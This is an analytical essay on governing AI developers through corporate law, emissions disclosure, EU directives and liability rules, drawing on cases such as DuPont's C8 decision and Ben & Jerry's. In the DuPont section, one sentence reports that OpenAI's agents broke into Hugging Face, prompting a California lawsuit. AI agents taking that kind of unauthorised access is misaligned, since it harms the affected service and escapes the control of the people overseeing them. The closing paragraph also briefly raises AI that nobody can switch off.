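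As adopted in 2022, the company-reporting directive would eventually have covered around 50,000 companies. European governments and the Parliament then decided that it cost businesses too much. They postponed most of it in 2025 and raised the thresholds in February 2026, so it now covers far fewer companies. They kept the requirement for limited assurance but dropped the plan to move to the stricter kind. The directive should still cover Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to report if their European sales, and those of a subsidiary or branch, are large enough. Non-European groups will first report on the 2028 financial year, and those reports will be published in 2029.

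The data-centre database started in 2024, and operators now report by May 15 each year. They do not have to report carbon emissions, and the Commission keeps each site's figures confidential. A developer that rents its computing does not have to file, because the duty falls on whoever owns or runs the building.

The AI Act ties disclosure to the model instead. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes energy use. If they don't know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing they used. Unlike California's law, this requirement covers a developer that rents all its chips. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Free, open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

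A voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google includes a form for the documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Developers use it to report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and a standard measure of the computing needed to run the model. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act's requirements still bind both companies. European regulators can therefore obtain these figures for each leading model. The public has no right to see them, and the information that developers must give to businesses building on their models need not include energy.

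### Financial and double materiality

American securities law uses financial materiality, under which a company discloses what matters to investors. The EU's company-reporting directive uses double materiality, under which a company must also disclose its significant effects on people and the environment, even if they never cost its investors anything.

The one-gigawatt gas plant shows how financial and double materiality differ. In 2023 the EPA estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes about $190 of damage worldwide, a figure the federal government has since largely stopped using. At that rate, the plant's annual emissions of 2.8 million tonnes cause about $530 million of damage. Where the law puts no price on carbon, the company pays none of it. Under financial materiality, the board could reasonably conclude that the emissions matter to investors only if they might lead to regulation,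 lawsuits or lost customers. Under double materiality, the company would have to disclose the emissions because the damage is large. It would also have to consider nitrogen oxides, which California's emissions law leaves out.

A weakness of double materiality is that the company makes the first judgment about which effects are significant, and there is no common unit for comparing a child's asthma with a tonne of carbon dioxide. Assurance firms can check that the company followed a sensible process, but they may be reluctant to overrule its conclusion. But Will's objection to duties owed to several groups is weaker here, because directors only have to describe the effects, not serve every group at once.

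The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would make double materiality hard to adopt in the United States. The court accepted that reducing emissions is a substantial public interest, but treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they help investors. A state law that required companies to assess their effects on society, regardless of any connection with investment, would probably face strict scrutiny.

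### From the report to the boardroom

Some disclosure laws make a company describe what its board does about the environment. Under European standards, a company reports who on the board oversees environmental matters, what expertise they have, how they learn of problems, and whether executives' pay depends on climate goals. The SEC's climate rule would have required a shorter description, and SB 261 relies on an international framework that also covers board oversight, but neither is operating. American listed companies must still describe the board's role in overseeing risk generally, which Alphabet can do without mentioning emissions.

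A company that has to name the responsible committee in such a description must first choose one, so the requirement can have an effect before anyone reads the disclosure. But the company can also comply by adding a line to a committee's charter, and the directors may then spend only a few minutes a year on the subject.

Directors pay closer attention to reports they must sign. A majority of a listed company's directors must sign its annual report, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it. In the EU, the board is collectively responsible for the sustainability report. If the parent company is outside the EU, the directors of its European subsidiary or the managers of its European branch are responsible for publishing its report, though they may have little say over its operations outside the EU. SB 253 does not require any director to sign the emissions report.

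SB 253 affects the board mainly through the duty of oversight, because directors must try to make sure the company can produce the report. The company has to measure the fuel each turbine burns, decide which sites it controls, and give the figures to the outside reviewer. If the reviewer finds that managers have left out a gas plant, the audit committee should hear about it. Directors who knew of the omission and approved the report anyway would be knowingly breaking the law.

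The duty requires an accurate report but does not limit the environmental impact reported. A derivative suit over a false report might not be useful, because the company might lose no more than the fine.

The figures could matter more at a public benefit corporation, because its directors must inform themselves before they balance competing interests. They would find it hard to claim they didn't know about emissions that their own company had measured and published. But the company reports emissions only after the board has made its decision. If a board approved turbines in 2026 and they began running in 2028, the public would see the first full-year figure in 2029, when the plant was already built and the company depended on its power.

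## Evidence from other companies on whether governance and disclosure reduce harm

AI developers are too few, and most are too young, for researchers to test statistically whether any of these mechanisms reduces harm. Decades of research on older industries, mainly on their pollution, has found that legal liability and public disclosure can change a company's emissions by several per cent, usually through measures that cost little. Board committees and climate-linked pay have a clearer effect on what companies report than on what they emit.

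### DuPont's decision to keep polluting

From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont used PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct a decision that executives made in May 1984. By then, DuPont's scientists knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in nature and built up in human blood. The company had moved its female workers out of the unit that used C8 after two of seven babies it monitored were born with defects. It had also just found C8 in its neighbours' tap water.

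The executives considered three options, which the table values in 1984 dollars. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted the company to stop using C8. They chose to change nothing, and the company later more than doubled production.

| Option | Cost to DuPont | Health cost to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | Profits worth about $1.1 billion | Avoided |
| Keep using C8 but incinerate the waste | About $19 million | Largely avoided |
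| Keep using C8 and change nothing | About $100 million if caught | At least $369 million |

An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. At the study's discount rate of 5.6%, running it indefinitely would have cost the equivalent of about $18 million upfront, for a total of about $19 million. It would have prevented harm worth almost twenty times that amount. The health estimate covers only six diseases that an independent panel linked to C8, among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts, and omits environmental damage.

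The calculation was different for stockholders. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements and related costs, but most of it came more than twenty years after the 1984 meeting. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, the largest payment, $670 million in 2017, was worth about $31 million in 1984, and all the payments together were worth about $100 million. The $19 million incinerator would therefore have saved stockholders money on average only if the chance of getting caught was above 19%.

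Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives thought the chance was that high, because it took four unlikely events to hold DuPont to account. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the neighbours' case. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's courts had just begun to let people sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people instead of handing it out. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

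This last step is the weakest part of the argument. Any path to discovery looks improbable when someone lists its details afterwards, and other lawyers or regulators might have exposed DuPont in another way. The documents also don't show that anyone at the meeting estimated *p*. A memo that left out important evidence recorded a "consensus" that C8 was not a hazard at low levels, so some executives may have been complacent rather than calculating. The rest of the arithmetic is more reliable. In 2023, DuPont and two companies that split from it agreed to pay $1.185 billion to American water systems over C8 and related chemicals. Counting all of it would lower the break-even chance only to about 14%.

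The DuPont case is discouraging for any form of governance that works through profit. The company had one of the most admired boards in America and scored well on environmental ratings. The documents contain no sign that its directors or chief executives took an active part in decisions about C8. They might have learned about it through a better reporting system, but directors loyal only to stockholders could still have made the same choice. A shareholder vote would probably not have helped either, since one large shareholder had too much to lose and the executives were unlikely to tell the others the facts.

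Liability deters harm better when the penalty comes sooner. If DuPont had paid ten years earlier, the payments would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have made financial sense if the chance of getting caught was above 7.4%. The two test decisions differ in how soon a penalty would come, if at all. California sued within four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so even a board that cares only about profit has reason to fear a similar accident. Carbon dioxide from permitted turbines does its harm slowly and all over the world, and nobody is likely to make the company pay for it.

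### Subsidiaries and toxic waste

DuPont is a single case, which Shapira and Zingales chose because a company with its reputation seemed among the least likely to pollute so badly. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested a similar idea on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They used a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, about who pays to clean up a toxic site when the subsidiary responsible is insolvent. Before then, courts in some parts of the country had made a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting site itself. Courts elsewhere already applied a narrow rule, so plants there could serve as a comparison group.

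Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to limit pollution, and their output did not rise. The increase in waste came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters most. Shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

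The study's design is strong because the companies did not choose which court covered their plants, although something else could have changed in those regions at the same time. The study suggests that managers respond to liability even when the cost is uncertain and far off. It also shows how a company can escape liability by arranging its ownership. xAI runs its turbines in Southaven through a subsidiary, MZX Tech. *Bestfoods* concerns contaminated land, which is a minor problem at a gas plant, but an AI developer could use a similar structure to limit its liability for other damage.

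### Committees, expertise and pay

Environmental committees seem to improve reporting. Gary Peters and Andrea Romi found in a 2014 study that American companies with such a committee, or with a chief sustainability officer, were more likely to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions.

It is less clear that any of this reduces emissions. In a 2017 study of 256 British companies between 2002 and 2014, Faizul Haque found that those with more independent directors, more women on the board, or pay tied to environmental and social goals took more initiatives to reduce carbon, but their emissions were no lower. Michelle Rodrigue, Michel Magnan and Charles Cho came to a similar conclusion in 2013 about American companies in polluting industries, and described their environmental governance as mostly symbolic.

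In a 2009 study of 469 American companies, Pascual Berrone and Luis Gomez-Mejia found that chief executives generally earned more when their companies polluted less. But companies with an environmental committee or an explicit policy of linking pay to environmental performance did not reward that performance any more than companies without one.

Other studies are more favourable. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor found in 2019 that large American companies reduced their emissions after they tied executives' pay to social and environmental criteria. A 2023 study by Shira Cohen and colleagues of more than 4,000 listed companies in 21 countries found that the share tying executives' pay to such criteria rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that did so improved on several environmental and social measures, though not financially. Swarnodeep Homroy and Aurélie Slechten found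 in 2019 that British companies emitted less when they had directors with environmental experience, particularly if those directors were well connected.

Companies choose their own committees, directors and pay plans, so the effects of these choices are hard to isolate in any of these studies. A company that has already decided to cut emissions may change its pay plan at the same time, which makes the plan look effective. A committee may look useless if a company set it up because it was already polluting heavily. The evidence therefore does not prove that committees fail. But if Alphabet added emissions to a committee's charter, better reports would be more likely to follow than cleaner power.

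Pay could matter more at an AI developer if a large enough share of it depended on meeting a carbon target. An executive who earns a small bonus for meeting the target, and far more if the share price rises, still has a strong incentive to choose the power supply that is available soonest, whatever its emissions.

### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations control many large companies in Northern Europe, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk, and these are the closest large group of companies to OpenAI in how they are controlled. In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that those owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. Foundation ownership may not fully explain these differences, because founders may be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already healthy.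 But the results are evidence against the view that a company without ordinary owners is bound to be badly run.

In a 2021 study of these companies, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen measured the "managerial distance" between each foundation and its company, meaning how separate their people and organisations were. Companies at a greater distance were more profitable, possibly because a foundation's board can judge managers more objectively when it does not also run the business. The distance is very small at OpenAI, where the foundation's and the company's boards have nearly the same members.

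These studies measured profit and survival, which are not the same as public benefit, and did not measure pollution. Many Danish foundations exist largely to keep a company going and to give away its dividends, so their purpose seldom conflicts with its business. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds about 28% of the shares but about 77% of the votes. In November 2025 it replaced much of the company's board, after the company had lost ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs. A foundation with a minority of the equity can therefore exercise real power, but this one used it for a commercial purpose. A Danish public authority supervises such foundations, much as the attorneys general supervise OpenAI's.

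### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

The best-known conflict between a company's mission and its owner involves the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own members and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

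Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn AI companies about the "Ben & Jerry's risk", as Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. They mean that guardians of a mission can hurt investors and also set back the mission itself. In the Ben & Jerry's case, several American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the Ben & Jerry's board and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever later separated its whole ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum.

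The boycotts probably explain only part of the fall in Unilever's value. Its costs were rising, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its attempt to buy a large consumer-health business. The case is more instructive about how much control the owner kept. The brand's directors could announce a policy, but Unilever could sign the contracts, and it dismissed the brand's chief executive.

Magnum has since gone further. In December 2025, Ben & Jerry's adopted a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made its long-serving chair ineligible. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed most of the board's lawsuit over Unilever's alleged interference, letting only claims about payments and governance continue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Magnum has accused the former chair of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum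 Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). The brand's charitable foundation warned in July that a funding cut threatened its operations, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to paying (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

Ben & Jerry's still has a social mission. In August 2026 it named three new independent directors with experience in fields such as environmental justice and civil rights (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Its owner, Magnum, calls the brand a "bold voice for social justice". Co-founder Ben Cohen says Magnum is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*). He was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben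 & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

Fried concludes that investors should be able to remove a mission's guardians by a large majority, since guardians who fear removal will compromise. This would avoid some disasters, but it would also make the guardians weakest on the decisions that cost investors the most. The dispute also supports a narrower conclusion, that guardians who do not control the money, the managers or the rules for their own appointment can lose even when the contract favors them. OpenAI's directors similarly found that their formal power was not enough in 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

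### What happens when companies must publish emissions

Disclosure has the best evidence of any mechanism in this section. Since 2013, Britain has required listed companies to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared those companies' European plants with plants owned by listed companies from other European countries. The companies subject to the rule cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, and their gross margins did not change significantly.

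The figures behind this result are unusually reliable because every plant was in the European Union's carbon market, which required verified emissions. The figures were also already public, so the new rule only made companies add them up and print the total where investors would see it. More complex companies, such as those with many plants, tended to cut their emissions less.

The result has weaknesses. Downar and colleagues had no data on plants outside Europe, so some companies may have moved emissions there undetected. Britain also introduced other environmental reporting rules at the same time. The estimated effect also varies with the method. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues put the cut at 14% to 18%. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, found about 16% for the same law, but they relied on voluntary reports and outside estimates. The 8% figure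 is the safest of these.

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found a reduction of almost the same size in the United States, using a different method. It examined the Environmental Protection Agency's facility reports, which covered more than 6,200 sites and about half the country's emissions in 2010. After the agency began publishing the data in 2012, American sites cut their emissions by 7.9% compared with similar sites in Canada, whose emissions had been public since 2004.

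The sites seem to have learned from one another. Differences in emissions between sites in the same industry shrank by 20% to 31%, and sites that looked dirtier than their peers in the published data made larger cuts. Cuts were also larger where a state's senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that managers feared new laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

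Sites in the programme began measuring their emissions in 2010, two years before anyone outside the government could see the results, and there was no significant cut in those years. The European Union's AI Act similarly makes developers document a model's energy use for regulators but not for the public. If AI developers behave like the operators of these sites, that requirement alone will save little energy.

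This part of the evidence is less certain than the main result because nobody had measured emissions at most of the sites before 2010, so Tomar had to estimate them. The comparison with Canada could also be misleading if something else changed in the United States after 2012. For example, cheap shale gas was replacing coal there, although the study allows for different trends in each industry.

Disclosure may also help with safety. Downar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hans Christensen and others, which examined an American law that required mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. Safety at those mines improved, even though the records were already public. This is a hopeful precedent for the incident reports that California and New York require from AI developers, though mine inspectors have clearer standards than anyone yet has for testing AI models.

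### Smaller effects and plants that change hands

Disclosure does not always reduce harm. In 2013 Daniel Matisoff compared American power plants whose owners reported their carbon emissions, either under state laws or to a voluntary international project, with similar plants whose owners did not. Neither kind of reporting had a detectable effect on emissions. How the information reaches people may matter, since few investors or neighbours would have looked for it in a state database.

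Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang studied the same federal programme as Tomar, but looked only at power plants. Plants that had to report cut their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7%. However, companies that also owned plants too small to report moved some of their emissions to those plants, which cancelled part of the reduction.

A company can also sell a polluting plant. Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu (2025) studied sales of polluting American factories and found that companies under environmental pressure sold plants to companies under less pressure, often the sellers' own suppliers, customers or partners. Pollution at the plants did not fall after the sale, but the sellers received better environmental ratings and spoke more about sustainability to investors. De Simone, Naaraayanan and Sachdeva (2024), in *Opening the brown box*, note that companies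 often meet emissions rules by shifting emissions or selling assets, and that the evidence on total emissions is mixed.

A study that follows companies can therefore count the sale of a plant as an improvement. Studies that follow individual plants, as Tomar's does, avoid the worst of this problem. Regulators who want to know whether a disclosure law works should also follow individual plants.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

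The disclosure studies mostly concern companies whose emissions were stable, while those of AI developers are growing quickly. Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level. If a disclosure rule had made them 8% lower, they would still have been 39% above the 2019 level. Google published its emissions throughout that period, so it may have made the easy cuts before the AI boom began.

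The studies also measure emissions from the fuel companies burn at their own sites. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that companies' Scope 3 emissions average 11.4 times their Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined. Emissions from rented computing usually fall in Scope 3, so a rule like Britain's would put little pressure on a developer that rents. The developer would have no polluting plant to sell, because its landlord would already own it.

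Speed is the largest difference. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre earns $10 billion a year, and gas turbines let it open six months earlier than a clean supply would. Opening early brings in $5 billion of extra revenue, while the turbines' carbon dioxide does about $530 million of damage a year, by the estimate given earlier. Reporting bad emissions figures would cost the company far less than paying for that damage. Not all of the extra revenue is profit, but even a company that had to pay for all the damage might still choose the turbines and switch to cleaner power later.

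The British companies that cut their emissions kept their margins, and the American plants in the *Bestfoods* study neglected pollution controls once their parent companies faced less liability. Both results suggest that disclosure and liability mainly lead companies to adopt measures that cost little relative to their business. AI developers have some measures of this kind. For example, selective catalytic reduction, a standard exhaust treatment, removes most of the nitrogen oxides from a gas turbine's exhaust and costs little compared with the chips the turbine powers. It is the closest equivalent to DuPont's incinerator, and publishing each plant's emissions might well persuade more boards to install it. But the treatment doesn't reduce carbon dioxide, which a board can avoid only by burning less gas or paying for expensive carbon capture.

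## Proposals to strengthen or widen directors' duties

Because liability and publicity have mostly led companies to take cheap precautions, some lawyers and social scientists want to change who sits on the board, whom it answers to, or what its mistakes cost the company. Most of them were concerned with dangerous models. The European Union's proposal covered the environment from the start, but lawmakers have since removed nearly everything it would have required of directors.

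### A compulsory safety committee

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have an AI Safety Committee. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular safety audits and hold managers to the results, much as an audit committee does with the accounts. Fan and Nguyen point to OpenAI, where the two leaders of the team working on controlling very advanced AI resigned in May 2024, even though a nonprofit with a safety mission controlled the company.

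A rule of this kind would be part of company law, so stockholders would normally enforce it. A company could avoid it by reincorporating in a state without such a rule. The proposal also covers only start-ups, so it would not apply to Alphabet or Meta.

Fan and Nguyen concede that the committee would cost start-ups money but argue that the danger justifies the expense. Three directors cost little compared with a data centre, so this is not much of a problem. Choosing the experts is harder. The law professor Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, wants boards to have more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people building the systems. According to Board Agenda's summary of the argument, the board that dismissed Sam Altman may have had too little distance because it contained so many AI experts. But directors who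 know nothing about AI can't tell whether a safety test is any good. A committee of two AI specialists and someone who has managed safety risks in aviation or nuclear power would partly address both concerns.

In the safety-warning test, experts on the committee would consider the warning. The full board could still release the model, because the proposal doesn't give the committee a veto, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

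The committee's remit would not cover the turbines unless lawmakers widened it. Strine describes a broader version that could include them. He thinks companies have given too much compliance work to audit committees, whose members are mainly financial experts. He would have each board create a committee for its own industry, responsible for obeying the law and for protecting people affected by the company's main business. An AI developer makes its money by running computers, so their power supply would easily fall within this committee's remit. The committee would need a member who understood air pollution. It would also need some authority, such as a right to refuse any large fossil-fuel plant. The record of environmental committees in older industries suggests that, without such authority, it would mostly improve the company's reports.

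### A second chamber for workers

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Ferreras (2025) proposes giving employees their own chamber beside the board that shareholders elect. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and the workers could veto major strategic decisions. This goes well beyond German law, under which employees of large companies elect half the supervisory board but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the deciding vote. Strine makes a much milder suggestion, which is to turn the board's pay committee into a workforce committee that also listens to employees' concerns.

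Ferreras argues that AI changes too quickly for outsiders to regulate it well, and that the people building a system learn what it can do long before any official does. Ferreras therefore concludes that these workers' ethical doubts should carry weight in every company decision. The workers would enforce this themselves through a veto, which takes effect immediately, whereas nearly every other mechanism in company law depends on somebody suing.

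The problem with a worker veto is that it would give still more power to employees who own shares and so have a profit motive. *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in an AI company "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their ordinary shareholders but gave the profit motive to people they could not operate without. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, they were awaiting a share sale. It went ahead the following February at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

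Ferreras does not discuss employees' shares. She could reply that a chamber with time to deliberate would behave better than a frightened workforce signing a letter over a weekend, and she may be right. Paying the workers' representatives only in cash would help a little, but the employees who elect them would still own stock.

The veto would matter most in the safety-warning test if the safety team could persuade its colleagues to give up money. It looks less promising for the turbines, partly because the people living near a power plant would have no vote in either chamber. Employees also held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The workers' representatives may not have known, but their seats did not prevent the fraud.

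### The European Union's due-diligence directive

In February 2022, the European Commission proposed a law on "due diligence", which here means looking for the harm a company does to people and the environment, including through its suppliers, and then preventing or reducing it. Beyond due diligence, Article 25 would have required directors to take into account how their decisions affected human rights, the climate and the environment in the short, medium and long term. Article 15 would have required large companies to adopt a plan compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

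National governments objected that Article 25 interfered with their company law, and the directive passed in 2024 omitted it. The 2026 revision removed the climate plan. The table compares the three versions, using the Council of the European Union's text of the revision and Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*.

| | Proposal, 2022 | Law, 2024 | Revision, 2026 |
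|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty to consider the environment | Yes | No | No |
| Climate plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU companies covered | Over 500 employees and €150 million in turnover, or less in some industries | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies covered, by turnover in the EU | Over €150 million, or less in some industries | Over €450 million | Over €1.5 billion |
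| Victims' right to damages | EU-wide rule | EU-wide rule | Mainly national law |
| Highest fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | No figure | A maximum of at least 5% | A maximum of 3% |

The loss of the directors' duty matters less than it seems. The duty would have applied only to companies formed under the law of an EU country, so the directors of a Delaware corporation would have been exempt. It also resembled the British duty to "have regard" to the environment, which gave ClientEarth little help in its case against Shell. And under the proposal, public supervisors would not have enforced the duty, which would have left enforcement mostly to companies and their shareholders.

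Dropping the requirement for a climate plan was a larger loss. The requirement also covered big foreign companies, and supervisors could have enforced it. Plans had to include targets for cutting emissions if climate change was one of the company's main risks or effects. The Council's text describes the requirement as disproportionate. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I The European Union Concludes CSDDD and CSRD Reforms* (2026) notes that companies subject to the EU's reporting rules must still disclose a climate plan if they have one, so a reluctant board has a small reason not to write one. The rest of the law was not designed to cover carbon dioxide emissions, and the 2022 proposal only required the Commission to consider, seven years later, whether due diligence should extend to effects on the climate.

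The remaining duty falls on the company, which must work out where serious harm is most likely, investigate those areas and take appropriate measures. It must consult people its business directly affects, such as, in the Council's example, those living beside a business partner's polluting plant. As a last resort, it must suspend a supplier that will not change. National authorities will enforce the rules, and anyone with good grounds can complain to them. Countries have until July 26, 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply a year later, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count of 2,907 companies that meet the new thresholds. They belong to 1,447 groups, a third of which have headquarters outside the EU.

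Opponents complained mainly about cost. The Council's text quotes an official report on Europe's competitiveness that called the due-diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". Defenders can answer that the law covers only very large companies and lets them address the worst harm first, without penalizing them for leaving lesser problems until later. ClientEarth's *CSDDD after Omnibus I* criticizes the rules as too weak, because companies now have to review their due diligence only every five years instead of every year, and victims face 27 different national laws. Will's objection to duties owed to everyone is weaker here, because a supervisor only has to check whether the company took the required steps.

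Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are well above the directive's threshold for European revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic may be above it by 2029. In the turbine test, a company that meets the threshold could still burn gas, but it would have to examine how the exhaust affects the neighbours, consult them and reduce any serious harm. Renting the computing from another company would not automatically end its responsibility, whereas under California's emissions law it normally does. The directive would probably add little in the case of the safety warning. A model that endangers lives might count as a threat to human rights, but the EU's AI Act addresses that danger much more directly.

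### Public enforcement of a company's purpose

Only stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) for failing to balance profit against its purpose. A state could extend this right to its attorney general, or to the people the company materially affects. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed Tallarita's article for Jotwell in 2024, lists derivative suits by outsiders among the experiments reformers might try. He also mentions directors appointed by outsiders and narrower exculpation clauses.

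The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI can do so because a charity controls it. Britain has a regulator for community interest companies, a form meant for social enterprises. The regulator can remove directors or sue in the company's name. But these companies must limit their dividends, which would drive away the investors that AI developers need.

An elected attorney general might use such a power to harass a company for its politics, or refuse to use it against a large local employer. If every affected person could sue, a company might face thousands of claims over one data centre. The European Commission's 2022 proposal dealt sensibly with both problems by letting anyone with objective grounds take a concern to a supervisor, who had to assess it and explain the result. Complainants with a legitimate interest could then ask a court to review the supervisor's decision, including a failure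 to act. This would filter out weak complaints without making the public depend on one official's goodwill.

A new plaintiff would still face the same lenient test of how a PBC's directors balanced the interests. An attorney general might succeed against a board that never read a safety warning, but would probably lose against one that read it and released the model anyway. If a board approved turbines without considering the neighbours' health, the neighbours might persuade a court to make it reconsider, but the board could then read a report on asthma and quickly approve the same turbines.

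Public enforcement would therefore be much more effective if the purpose were specific. A charter could forbid releasing a model that had failed a named test, or set a limit on emissions. In a 2022 paper, Seth Baum and Andrea Owe argued that AI ethics pays too little attention to the natural world and should draw on environmental ethics. Charters could reflect this by naming ecosystems as well as people in the company's purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to benefit humanity, so damage to a river matters to their stated purpose only to the extent that it harms people. The broader wording would give an enforcer a reason to object even when no human victim could be found.

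### Strict and personal liability

All these proposals try to make directors care about something besides stockholders. Strict liability would keep directors' duties the same but change what is good for stockholders. Victims would enforce it by suing the company.

Suppose releasing a model now, instead of after three more months of testing, would earn $2 billion. Releasing it now also carries a 3% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, which the extra testing would prevent. Assume that victims would recover a tenth of their losses on average if they had to prove carelessness.

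| Rule | What the company can expect to pay | Better choice for stockholders |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove carelessness | 3% of $10 billion, or $0.3 billion | Release |
| Strict liability, and the company can pay in full | 3% of $100 billion, or $3 billion | Delay |
| Strict liability, but the company has only $40 billion | 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion | Release |

In the second case, a board loyal only to its stockholders has good reason to delay. The business judgment rule would still protect directors who honestly thought the accident less likely and went ahead, so the reform relies more on the company's incentives than on the threat of a suit against the board. Limited liability can undo the reform, as the third case shows. Strine would extend liability up the chain of ownership to the first company with enough money to pay, or to the individual investors if there were none.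 That would also prevent a developer from hiding a dangerous business in a thinly funded subsidiary.

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, gives a reason to doubt that strict liability would change much. Courts can usually trace harm from AI to a company's failure in design, testing, warnings or supervision, so existing law already covers most of it. Petrin finds two narrow gaps: harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care, and offences that require intent or knowledge that no person had. Strine replies that a person walking near a driverless car can't be expected to prove that its software behaved reasonably. But over time he would allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their system is safe, and safer than human judgment alone.

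Petrin considers strict liability specific to AI theoretical for now, although the AI LEAD Act, a bill before Congress, contains liability rules. Petrin also argues that outside liability helps to define directors' duties. If courts keep holding companies liable for releasing chatbots without adequate testing, directors will find it harder to say they did not know such testing mattered.

Lawmakers could go further and make directors or officers pay penalties personally. There is some precedent in a 1975 case, in which the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined $250. Larger penalties would get more attention, but they might also drive careful people off boards, and companies would try to insure against them. Petrin expects the law to move instead towards judging the company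 as a whole, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal part.

Strict liability suits the safety warning much better than it suits pollution from the turbines. A neighbour with asthma would still have to prove that the plant caused it, which is hard in an area with motorways and other factories. For carbon dioxide, nobody could trace the flood that harmed a particular victim to one plant's emissions. A charge on each tonne emitted needs no such proof. At the $190 a tonne used earlier, the one-gigawatt plant would pay about $530 million a year, which the board would notice even if it did not care about the climate.

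### The case for regulating instead

Tallarita doubts that any board reform can contain the worst risks, because people seeking profit find ways around such reforms. In 2023, for example, Microsoft could have come close to buying OpenAI without paying OpenAI's shareholders by hiring Altman and his staff. A company that firmly restricted its own pursuit of profit would also attract less capital than rivals that stayed vague about profit. Corporate governance deals with unforeseen events by giving someone the right to decide what happens to the company's assets, but that right is no help if the asset is an AI system that nobody can switch off. He therefore wants governments to impose controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

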